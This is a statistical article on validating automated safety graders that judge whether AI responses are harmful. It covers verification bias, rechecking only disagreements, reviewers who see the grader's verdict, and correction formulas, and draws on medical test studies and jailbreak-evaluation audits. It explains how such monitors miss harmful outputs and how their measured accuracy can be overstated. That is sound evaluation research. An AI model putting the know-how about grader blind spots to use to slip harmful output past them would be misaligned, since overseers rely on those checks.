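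This has happened in published research. Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a cervical cancer screening test in which 122 of 435 women had the reference examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the researchers had found no misses. A single miss would have cut the figure to 70%. By contrast, a study of a heart scan found 32 misses, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only three points.

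Cronin and Vickers also ran simulations with 5,000 patients. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher test result than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true value was 0.75. When about 10% of patients, mostly those with high test results, had the reference test, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. When all patients had it, the range was 0.73 to 0.77.

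The confidence intervals understated the uncertainty. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data to see how much the estimate varies. With 10% of patients checked, only 77% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value. If the observed data include no misses, no resample will include any either, so the interval doesn't reflect the possibility that misses were absent by chance. Checking more patients did not necessarily help, because the number of misses found matters more than the total number of labels. In a version where 60% had the reference test but almost none of them had low results, only 67% of the intervals contained the true value.

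The correction fails if no unflagged items are labeled, because m becomes zero divided by zero. The 670 labels on items the invented grader flagged are compatible with any sensitivity from 4% to 100%.

In one prostate study, doctors biopsied almost only men whom a test had flagged. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test. Doctors recommended a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Using three tests is better than relying on one, because ultrasound or PSA can reveal a cancer that MRI missed, just as a second automated grader can reveal harmful responses that the first one missed. But cancers that all three tests miss remain undetected. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged something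 on his scan.

The correction raised the specificity of MRI from 51% to 79% and barely changed its sensitivity, from 87.5% to 87.9%. Day and colleagues consider the method valid for their data because of that one biopsy. The biopsy does make it possible to compute the formula, but the published totals imply that the man did not have cancer, so the correction counted the other 220 as cancer-free too. If he had had cancer, the correction would have counted all 220 as having it, and the sensitivity of MRI would have dropped to about 7%. The improvement in specificity is much more reliable, since even a few dozen undetected cancers would change it little.

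### An audit that labelled only flagged responses

The largest recent audit of safety graders has no labels on unflagged responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 100 requests from HarmBench and used them in five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. One attack simply repeated the request. A version of the StrongREJECT grader, fine-tuned to score responses from 0 to 1, graded every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

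The researchers labelled 2,370 of these responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. Hired labellers first had to pass a ten-item quiz. The researchers later reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with them on 95%. Everyone rated willingness to help on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response counted as harmful if it scored 3 or higher. Malicious code that would not run could therefore still count as harmful.

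People judged 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but it also reports that the number of responses falls steadily from score 1 to score 5, which confirms that most were harmless. StrongREJECT's precision on this set was therefore 22%.

Schwinn and colleagues give a practical reason for skipping unflagged responses. Most attack attempts fail, and one method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. Labelling the failures would have used up the budget on responses that both the grader and people rate as safe, and would have turned up few informative disagreements. Skipping them is sensible for studying false alarms, but it leaves the misses unmeasured. Labelling a random sample of unflagged responses could have put an upper limit on the miss rate for a small part of the budget.

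The low precision matters for the attacks in this study because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being counted as a success even if every response is harmless.

Low precision is also compatible with the much better results that Souly and colleagues reported for StrongREJECT. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would have a precision of 23% if 1% of the responses were harmful. The audit could not report what share of all responses was harmful because nobody read the unflagged ones.

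### Why the other graders scored close to 50%

Schwinn and colleagues also tested four other graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They selected 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. Many of the accuracies were close to 50%. On direct requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the cutoff did not help either. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the area under JailJudge's ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

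The paper concludes that graders are on average only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. That conclusion is too strong because of how the paper selected responses. The invented grader is 96% accurate, but on a balanced sample of its own flags, half harmful and half harmless, it would label every response harmful and score exactly 50%. So would any other grader tested on a balanced sample of its own flags, however accurate it was. The audit tested its four graders on a balanced sample of StrongREJECT's flags, so the more closely one of them resembles StrongREJECT, the closer its score must be to 50%.

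A grader with different weaknesses should do better. Suppose a second grader has the same flag rates as the invented grader for blatant harms, subtle harms, plain refusals and borderline responses, but its errors are independent within each group. The invented grader's 385 correct flags are 285 blatant harms and 100 subtle ones, and the second grader would flag 83% of them. The 285 false alarms are 85 plain refusals and 200 borderline responses, and the second grader would clear 86% of them. Its accuracy on a balanced sample of the invented grader's flags would be about 84%, slightly below the 87% for a balanced sample of all responses, because hard cases are more common among the false alarms. Scores near 50% therefore suggest that the four graders share many of StrongREJECT's mistakes, that they are poor at judging these responses for other reasons, or both.

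Other results in the audit also suggest that the graders share mistakes. On some requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When three of them mislabelled a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time, depending on the grader. Using one of these graders to check StrongREJECT's flags would therefore catch few of the false alarms.

The design cannot show how accurate any of the five graders is over all responses. It leaves out the easy refusals that StrongREJECT correctly left unflagged, and the other four graders probably classify most of those correctly too. If StrongREJECT had flagged 5% of all responses and only 22% of those flags were correct, false alarms would make up about 4% of all responses, and its overall accuracy could still be as high as 96%. Its accuracy could also be much lower if many of the unflagged responses were harmful.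 The audit has no data on how many were, so its results do not contradict the high agreement in earlier validations that included unflagged responses.

### Corrected success rates and attack progress

Schwinn and colleagues use their labels to correct attack success rates by multiplying each rate by the grader's precision. In the paper's most prominent example, Best-of-N goes from the most successful attack to the least successful. This is good evidence that false alarms can change the ranking of attacks, though the exact corrected rates are less reliable.

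The multiplication removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the grader missed. In the invented evaluation, it would lower the reported harm rate from 6.7% to 3.9%, below the true rate of 5%. It would understate the rate more for an attack whose successes are mostly subtle than for one whose successes are blatant, so the corrected ranking of attacks could also be wrong.

The calculation also depends on the number of flagged responses per request. At 22% precision, a single flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. If flags were independent, five flagged responses would have about a 70% chance of including at least one real success. But false alarms probably cluster on particular requests, which would lower that chance. Schwinn and colleagues sensibly recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

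Selection also affects the paper's finding that responses did not become consistently more harmful over the course of an attack. An early refusal would normally go unflagged, so it would never enter the data. An attack that turned refusals into harmful answers could therefore look as though it had made no progress. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the filter probably increased the share of non-refusals, and that this explains why harmfulness starts relatively high and does not rise.

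### Keeping the requests that graders judge best

To make future evaluations more reliable, Schwinn and colleagues created ReliableBench, a subset of their 100 requests. They ranked the requests by the graders' average accuracy on each and kept the top 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a figure caption.

This narrows the spectrum in the same way as a medical study that leaves out difficult patients. The graders haven't changed, and they still do badly on the other 59 requests. A researcher who uses ReliableBench will get fewer grading errors, which is useful for comparing attacks on its 41 requests. But the researcher will learn little about the kinds of harm that graders find hard to judge, which a developer may care about most.

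Part of the gain is probably also luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels on which they then measured the improvement. Each request had on average 27 to 66 labelled responses, depending on the set used, so some requests will look easy by chance. Even if all 100 were equally hard, picking the 41 with the highest measured accuracy would raise the average by roughly 3 to 9 points. The researchers checked that the chosen requests were easier across different models and attacks, but new responses would be a better test.

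StrongREJECT's flags may also have been mostly correct on some of the "easy" requests. A grader that flags nearly everything would have high accuracy on those requests without being any better at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

The paper's other dataset, JudgeStressTest, does the opposite. It contains 971 responses that at most one of the four graders labelled correctly, so their average accuracy on it cannot exceed 25%. It could help developers find weaknesses in a new grader, but a low score would not measure its accuracy in normal use.

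### What turns up among unflagged responses

Wan and colleagues labelled all 1,040 responses in their study of the GCG attack. The HarmBench classifier flagged 33 responses, of which 27 were real successes, and missed another 21 successes, so its sensitivity was 56%. If the researchers had labelled only the 33 flagged responses, they would have found a precision of 82% and none of the misses. If they had also labelled a random 10% of the unflagged responses and ignored the rest, they would have found about two misses and calculated a sensitivity of around 93%.

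Misses can be even more common outside safety grading. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed or failed each test conversation, and people also read the conversations that it passed. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In another batch, the check passed all 100 conversations, so reading only the failures would have missed all 23 separate defects that the reviewers confirmed.

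The causes differ from those in a typical safety grader. A language model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, matched the brand's tone and personalised its replies. But the pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

The language model's notes covered many more suspected bugs than the pipeline caught. Of 220 conversations that all passed, 125 had notes about suspected bugs. In 114 of these, the notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The model recorded 113 of those under the brand's tone because the scoring system had no suitable category. The low catch rate therefore measures the whole pipeline and provides little evidence of how well language models detect errors. A safety evaluation can have the same problem if people validate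 a grader's written explanations or detailed scores but the published harm rate depends on a different output.

The test conversations included many difficult scenarios, such as changed orders and dietary restrictions, so the check might catch a larger share of problems in ordinary use. The samples are small, and some batches count recurring problems while others count individual defects, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

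People who read every conversation can still overlook defects that the grader missed. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review the same 80 conversations without seeing the automated results. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 conversations on which they disagreed, one reviewer had overlooked a real defect.

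## How reference labels come to favour the grader

The calculations so far have mostly treated the reference label as the truth, but the grader's output can influence how people choose that label. A reviewer may recheck only the responses where the grader's verdict differed from the first label, or may see the verdict before choosing a label. Either practice can raise the measured agreement without making the grader more accurate.

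### Rechecking only the disagreements

Clinical researchers argued about this in the 1990s, when they were evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia against an imperfect older method. When the two disagreed, either could be wrong, so many researchers ran a third test on the disputed samples and changed the older method's result wherever the third test contradicted it. This procedure became known as discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that it overestimates sensitivity and specificity even if the third test is perfect.

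Suppose a grader and a labeller both judge 1,000 responses. Each makes 100 errors, 60 of them on the same responses.

| | Responses | Agree at first | Agree after a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the grader wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the labeller wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 960 |

The grader's true accuracy is 90%, and it agrees with the labeller on 92% of responses. A reviewer who never makes mistakes then rechecks the 80 disagreements and corrects the labeller's 40 errors, which raises agreement to 96%. Nobody rechecks the 60 shared errors, so they still count in the grader's favour. In general,

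agreement after a perfect review = true accuracy + share of responses that both got wrong

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, advises against the practice. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains that the revision can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. In the invented example, even tossing a coin for each of the 80 disagreements would settle about half of them in the grader's favour and raise agreement to 96%, the same as with the perfect reviewer.

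The FDA illustrates the effect with 220 patients. A new test and an older method agree on 211 of them (95.9%). A perfect test shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, so revising the older method's results for those eight patients raises agreement to 219 (99.5%). The new test's sensitivity is 98% when calculated from the revised results, but its true sensitivity is 86%, because the revision doesn't correct the results of six sick patients whom both methods missed.

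Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward, that it depends on the accuracy of all three tests, and that a low share of abnormal samples particularly affects the estimate of sensitivity. This matters for graders because harm is often rare. In the invented evaluation of 10,000 responses, the grader misses 115 of the 500 harmful ones. If the first labeller also missed 50 of those 115 and a perfect reviewer rechecked only the disagreements, measured accuracy would be half a percentage point too high, but measured sensitivity would be 86% (385/450) when the true figure is 77%.

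Hadgu also objected to the method in principle. In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), he called it unscientific because the new test helps determine which patients count as diseased.

### The case for rechecking disagreements

It is reasonable to recheck disagreements, because first labels contain errors. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared software with laboratory technologists at spotting bacterial colonies on culture plates. Supervisors or laboratory directors reviewed images of the disputed plates, and one explanation they recorded was that the technologist had missed a colony. Without a second look, the labellers' mistakes count as errors by the grader, even when the grader is better than they are.

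Whether rechecking helps depends on how many errors the grader and the labeller share. In the table, both are 90% accurate and only the number of shared errors varies.

| Shared errors, out of 100 each | Raw agreement | After a perfect review of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 91% |
| 30 | 86% | 93% |
| 60 | 92% | 96% |
| 90 | 98% | 99% |

If the errors were independent, about 10 would coincide, and rechecking would move the figure from 8 points too low to 1 point too high. If more than a third of the errors coincide, raw agreement is closer to the truth than the rechecked figure. A labeller and a grader probably share many errors on subtle harms, which are hard for both, but a validation can't measure how many unless it also rechecks agreements.

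Rechecking disagreements is better suited to comparing two graders. An error that both graders make lowers their accuracies equally, so only their disagreements affect the difference. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* used this approach to compare an updated diagnostic model with its predecessor. The researchers reviewed only 307 of 4,302 episodes and took other inputs from outside the comparison. They estimated the new model's specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation, and both methods gave a sensitivity of 99.1%. These absolute figures depend on the outside inputs, and uncertainty about those inputs widened the intervals.

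Researchers can also investigate disagreements without changing the headline result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports extra tests on disputed samples but does not recalculate the panel's performance. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports an "improved" agreement of 95.3% on positive samples after extra testing, although 34 of the 62 disputed results remained unresolved.

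### A grader of code hallucinations

Dasu, Kundu and Tan rechecked disagreements when they validated a grader in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026). They gave 17 language models programming requests that nobody could satisfy, such as using a software package that does not exist, along with similar requests that were possible. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the responses into hallucinations, refusals and correct answers. For each impossible request, it saw a short note explaining why the request was impossible.

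One author labelled 138 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, then rechecked each disagreement with the grader against the response and the grading rules. The published agreement of 94%, with a kappa of 0.91, is between the grader and the labels after this review.

| Final human label | Grader: hallucination | Grader: refusal | Grader: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
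| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The grader matches 130 of the 138 final labels (94%). Because the author rechecked only disagreements, agreement before the review was at most 94%. If the author changed eight labels to match the grader, for example, agreement rose from 88% to 94%. Dasu and colleagues do not report how many labels changed, so the size of any increase is unknown.

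Even if the review settled every disagreement correctly, the grader's true accuracy would still be uncertain, because the grader and the author could both be wrong in some of the 130 cases where they agreed. Five such errors would put the true accuracy at 91%. A false claim in the notes, such as that a package did not exist, could mislead them both.

Some evidence also suggests that the author did not simply defer to the grader. Eight disagreements remained after the review. The author and the grader agreed on only 67% of 42 responses on the finer question of how the model behaved when it hallucinated, and Dasu and colleagues call the results based on those labels indicative rather than exact.

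The review may even have slightly understated the grader's accuracy. Dasu and colleagues say that most disagreements involved a response that used a real package but invented one of its functions, which is a hallucination by their own definition. In five of the eight remaining disagreements, the grader called the response a hallucination and the author called it correct. If these are the responses with invented functions, the grader may have been right.

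### Labellers who see the verdict

Knowing a test's result may change how a person interprets the reference standard, which is called review bias. Pavlou and colleagues explain that a positive result can make a radiologist search harder for signs of disease. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the two large analyses of study design described earlier, studies without blinding had diagnostic odds ratios 1.3 times (1.0 to 1.9) and 1.1 times (0.8 to 1.6) as high as blinded ones.

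Even partial deference to the grader changes the result considerably. Suppose the labeller in the 1,000-response example sees the grader's verdicts and gives way on half of the 80 responses they would otherwise have disagreed on. On average, this corrects 20 of the labeller's errors and introduces 20 new ones. The labels are still 90% accurate, but agreement rises from 92% to 96%. A perfect review of the remaining disagreements would raise agreement to 98%, because the labeller and the grader now share 80 errors.

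The largest human check of a grader described here may have this problem. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, studied how the contents of an AI agent's memory affect its answers. GPT-5.4 graded each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or neutral. Five authors reviewed 5,160 of these verdicts and agreed with 4,859 (94.2%).

Seo and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers could see the grader's verdicts. They write that they "manually review" judgments and correct the disagreements, which suggests that the verdicts were visible, but could also mean that they compared the verdicts with labels people had already assigned blind. If the verdicts were visible, 94.2% is the share that no reviewer objected to, and it probably overstates how often people would have chosen the same label independently.

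The pooled figure also combines two different results. The reviewers agreed with 92.8% of 4,200 verdicts on recommendations and opinions, and with all 960 verdicts on email summaries and drafts. The perfect agreement could mean that the emails were easy to judge or that reviewers checked those verdicts less critically.

The review was still worthwhile for the study's main results. Seo and colleagues replaced the 301 verdicts that reviewers rejected. In 265 of these, the grader had wrongly labelled a neutral answer as taking a side. Correcting labels can make a reported rate more accurate even when the agreement figure is a poor estimate of the grader's accuracy.

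### Graders that help to write the labels

Incorporation bias occurs when the test under evaluation is part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for blocked brain shunts, tubes that drain excess fluid. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, and the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. In one of the large analyses, studies with incorporation had diagnostic odds ratios 1.4 times as high as studies without it, but the interval from 0.7 to 2.8 includes no effect.

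Incorporation is easy to introduce when several graders vote on a label. Suppose three graders each choose between two labels by tossing a coin. Each grader is only 50% accurate, but it will agree with the majority 75% of the time, because it is part of that majority unless the other two both disagree with it.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared many ways of prompting language models to grade text. In one of its three tasks, the reference labels came partly from the graders' own consensus, which the researchers acknowledge weakens their findings about accuracy. A grader that shares the majority's mistakes would appear more accurate against these labels than one that avoids them.

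Labellers can consult other people without creating this problem. The two researchers who labelled responses for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* may have made some of the same errors as the grader, but they settled disagreements only with each other, so the grader did not influence which labels they reconsidered.

### Different checks for flagged and unflagged items

In differential verification, unlike partial verification, every item gets a reference label, but the labelling method depends on the test result. A medical example is PIOPED, a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no evidence of a clot during a year of follow-up.

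According to Pavlou and colleagues, a normal scan was right 96% of the time if those 74 patients were included and 91% if they were excluded. These figures imply that five of the 57 patients had clots and that the researchers counted none among the other 74. A year without symptoms is weaker evidence than an X-ray because a small clot could go unnoticed, so 96% may be too high. But doctors may have sent the more worrying patients for the X-ray, which would make 91% too low. The PIOPED researchers thought the true figure was between the two, probably closer to 96%.

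Differential verification has a larger estimated effect than missing blinding. The two analyses of study design found diagnostic odds ratios 2.2 times (1.5 to 3.3) and 1.6 times (0.9 to 2.9) as high in studies that used differential verification. With the first estimate, a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity would look about 86% accurate.

A safety team could easily do the same by sending flagged responses to an expert and having someone skim the rest. Suppose that, in the invented evaluation, the expert labels all 670 flagged responses correctly, while the person skimming the other 9,330 recognises the 15 blatant harms but only 25 of the 100 subtle ones. The team would then count 40 misses instead of 115 and calculate a sensitivity of 385 / 425 = 91% instead of the true 77%. Precision would still be correct at 57%. The team would have a label for every response, so the usual correction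 for partial verification would not help.

### Leaving out items without a clear verdict

Graders sometimes return no usable verdict, because their output does not follow the required format or a content filter blocks the request. Medical tests also produce unclear results, and excluding those results usually makes the test look more accurate than it is. Pavlou and colleagues instead recommend reporting them in a separate row and calculating accuracy by an "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts every unclear result as an error.

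Suppose a grader receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. It flags 72 of the harmful ones, clears 8 and returns no verdict on 20. It clears 81 of the harmless ones, flags 9 and returns no verdict on 10.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 90% |
| Count them as flags | 92% | 81% |
| Count them as unflagged | 72% | 91% |
| Count them as errors | 72% | 81% |

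Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of heart scans in which the intention-to-diagnose rule gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other approaches. The FDA suggests calculating accuracy twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative.

Validation of a safety grader is most useful when it treats unparsed verdicts the same way as the main evaluation. If the evaluation counts them as "harmless", the validation should too. If the evaluation drops those responses, accuracy on the remaining ones is relevant, but the harm rate then describes only the responses that the grader could process. This omission could be serious when a content filter caused the missing verdicts, because filters are designed to block harmful text.

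If the 30 responses that a content filter blocked in *MUSE* were counted as errors, the grader's agreement with people would fall from 66% to 55%. The lower figure is a harsh measure of the grader's reasoning, but it fairly describes how often the whole system returned the label a person would choose.

In the code-hallucination study, some models used up their output limit before answering. The grader often labelled these empty responses as refusals, perhaps because its notes described the task as impossible. Dasu and colleagues therefore used a fixed rule to class them as a type of hallucination, which affected 33 of 6,137 responses. For one model, MiniMax-M3, this raised the hallucination rate by about five points compared with counting only finished responses. They published both the rule and its effect, so readers can choose to count these responses differently.

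Excluding items can also make a grader look worse. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* left out the most toxic sentences to protect its human labellers. Those sentences were probably among the easiest to recognise as toxic, so leaving them out may have lowered the measured accuracy.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

Some responses have no clear label because the grading rules can be read in more than one way. Researchers often drop these items or take a majority vote. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what is lost when raters must choose a single answer. The final version is titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

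A rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment. If forced to pick one, the rater may habitually pick "not toxic", while a grader that also rates both labels as reasonable habitually picks "toxic". The two will appear to disagree. If they had the same habit, their agreement would wrongly suggest that both found only one label reasonable. Forced choices can therefore make a grader look worse or better, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that the raters' underlying views cannot be recovered from forced choices alone.

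Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as graders on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The analysis had to treat two of the raters' options, "not toxic" and "hard to say", as one category. The researchers therefore varied their assumption about how many raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable label. They then measured how often each model would agree with people about whether to remove a comment.

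| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed most with the majority label throughout, but at 30% it made the right decision about a third less often than Mistral Small. Mistral Small's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that flagged every comment would show the same pattern if the share of comments counted as toxic rose from 6% to 100%. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of assumption can reverse a ranking than that Mistral Small is a good grader.

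Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters a "maybe" option where possible, so that their answers record the ambiguity. More ratings per item also help. In their simulations, decisions based on one person's rating differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Dropping the ambiguous items would give a cleaner agreement figure, but the grader would still have to label similar items in the real evaluation.

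### Rechecking some of the agreements

To correct the bias from discrepant resolution, researchers need to recheck some agreements as well as the disagreements. The FDA considers this essential for an unbiased estimate and says the recheck must use a reference standard, not another imperfect test.

In the 1,000-response example, a reviewer could recheck all 80 disagreements and a random 20% of the 920 agreements, which is 184 responses. On average, 12 of those 184 would be shared errors. Each sampled response represents five, so the reviewer would estimate 60 shared errors and 860 agreements on the right label. Adding the 40 disagreements in which the grader was right gives 900 correct verdicts, which matches the true accuracy of 90%. The reviewer would read 264 responses instead of 1,000, and the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points.

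A very small recheck would leave much uncertainty. If a reviewer found no errors among 30 randomly chosen agreements, the true rate of shared errors could still be as high as about 10%. For a validation set as small as the 138 responses in the code-hallucination study, rechecking everything would be simpler.

The reviewer should not know which responses were disagreements, since they would be likely to scrutinise some labels more than others. The reviewer also has to be better than the first labeller at recognising the errors in question. If both mistake the same plausible but harmless set of instructions for a harmful one, the error will remain after the recheck.

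## Correcting reported harm rates, and how a selected calibration set spoils the correction

A team that knows how often its grader errs can correct the harm rate it reports. It estimates the grader's error rates from a calibration set, which is a group of responses that humans have labelled. There are several correction formulas, and each works only if the calibration set resembles the full evaluation in a particular way. If it doesn't, the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the raw one, even if every human label is right.

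### How grader errors enter the reported rate

A reported harm rate is the sum of the grader's correct flags and its false alarms:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented evaluation, this is 0.05 × 77% + 0.95 × 3% = 6.7%. The same grader would be wrong by a different amount for a model with a different true rate.

| True harm rate | Reported harm rate |
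|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 40.0% |

Lee and colleagues derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel:

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For the invented grader, this is 3 / (3 + 23) = 11.5%. Below that rate it overstates harm, and above it understates harm.

The grader also shrinks the reported differences between models. Each extra percentage point of true harm adds only 0.74 points to the reported rate. If a developer cut harmful responses from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall from 6.7% to 3.7%, so a fivefold improvement would look less than twofold. The factor of 0.74 is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose flags are unrelated to harm.

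### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their method solves the equation above for the true rate. The reported rate equals (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, so subtracting the first term and dividing by J gives

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

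For the invented grader, (6.7% − 3%) / 0.74 = 5%.

Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for language-model judges. Their positive class is "correct", which corresponds to "harmless" here. The formula works with either class, as long as all inputs use the same one. With "harmless" as the positive class, the invented grader has a reported rate of 93.3%, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 77%, and the formula gives 95% harmless. Mixing the conventions by combining the 6.7% harm rate with the 77% specificity would give a harm rate of −22%.

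### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which a group of statisticians introduced in 2023, does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. Its basic form, the difference estimator, measures how far the grader's rate is from the human one on the calibration set and applies that difference to the whole evaluation:

corrected rate = reported rate + (share of calibration set that is harmful − share of calibration set that the grader flags)

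A random calibration set from the invented evaluation would be 5% harmful on average, and the grader would flag 6.7% of it. The correction is therefore −1.7 points, which lowers the reported harm rate from 6.7% to 5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these two estimators with a tuned version of prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = share of calibration set that is harmful + λ × (reported rate − share of calibration set that the grader flags)

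Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, while setting it to 0 ignores the grader and uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how informative the grader is, and is about 0.55 for the invented grader.

For yes-or-no labels, they show that the tuned version is equivalent in large samples to an estimator built from the average human label for each verdict:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of unflagged responses that are harmful

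This "verdict-based" estimator uses the same reasoning as the Begg and Greenes correction. In the invented evaluation, it gives 0.067 × 57.5% + 0.933 × 1.23% = 5%.

### What each kind of selection preserves

The estimators need different things from the calibration set, so a selection that ruins one may leave another unharmed.

| How people chose the items | Sensitivity and specificity | Precision, and harm among unflagged items | Accuracy and kappa | Diagnostic odds ratio | Estimators that still work |
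|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | All |
| By true label, at random within each class | Preserved | Changed | Changed | Preserved | Rogan-Gladen |
| By verdict, at random within each verdict | Changed | Preserved | Changed | Preserved | Verdict-based |
| By difficulty | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | None |

The difference estimator works only with a random sample. It needs false alarms and misses to be as common in the calibration set as in the whole evaluation, and the other three kinds of selection change how common they are in the calibration set.

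Sampling weights can correct for selection by label or verdict, but rarely for selection by difficulty, because people usually pick clear or tricky examples by eye.

### The estimators applied to selected sets

The next table applies each formula to calibration sets from the invented evaluation. It uses the average composition of each set and ignores random variation in that composition. The true rate is 5% and the uncorrected rate is 6.7%.

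| Calibration set | Rogan-Gladen | Difference estimator | Verdict-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Half harmful, half harmless, typical mix | 5.0% | 16.7% | 24.3% |
| Half flagged, half unflagged | −34.5% | −14.0% | 5.0% |
| All flagged responses and 20% of the rest | −8.3% | −3.6% | 5.0% |
| Blatant harms and plain refusals | 6.1% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Subtle harms and borderline responses | −44.3% | 21.7% | 40.7% |
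| Blatant harms and borderline responses | −17.7% | −0.8% | 11.0% |
| Subtle harms and plain refusals | 11.6% | 31.2% | 37.9% |

Of all the wrong answers in this table, only the 6.1% is closer to the truth than the uncorrected rate.

The figure of 16.7% comes from treating a class-balanced set as a random sample. People label 100 of the 200 items harmful, and the grader flags 80. The grader therefore appears to undercount harm by 10 percentage points, which the difference estimator adds to the 6.7%. In the real evaluation the grader overcounts harm, so both the sign and the size of the correction are wrong.

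The Rogan-Gladen estimates are negative because the correction applies the grader's false positive rate on the hard cases, 20%, to the whole evaluation. At that rate, the grader would flag about 20% of responses even if none were harmful. It flagged 6.7%, so only a negative harm rate fits the formula. The partly labelled set also makes specificity look too low, though by less.

Readers can tell that a negative harm rate is wrong, but they would have no reason to suspect the 6.1% from the clear-cut set, which is also wrong. Software can also hide a negative estimate. The interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend replaces limits below 0% with 0%, which is reasonable when a small negative value arises by chance. If a program did the same to the estimate from the hard cases, the reported harm rate would be 0%, as if the model had never produced a harmful response.

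Chance alone sometimes produces a negative value. In a random class-balanced set of 200, the grader has about a 3% chance of making seven or more false alarms on the 100 harmless items, which would push the estimate below zero. Smaller deviations from the expected three false alarms also change the corrected rate, which would be 7.5% with one false alarm and 1.0% with six.

### Which distribution shifts the correction survives

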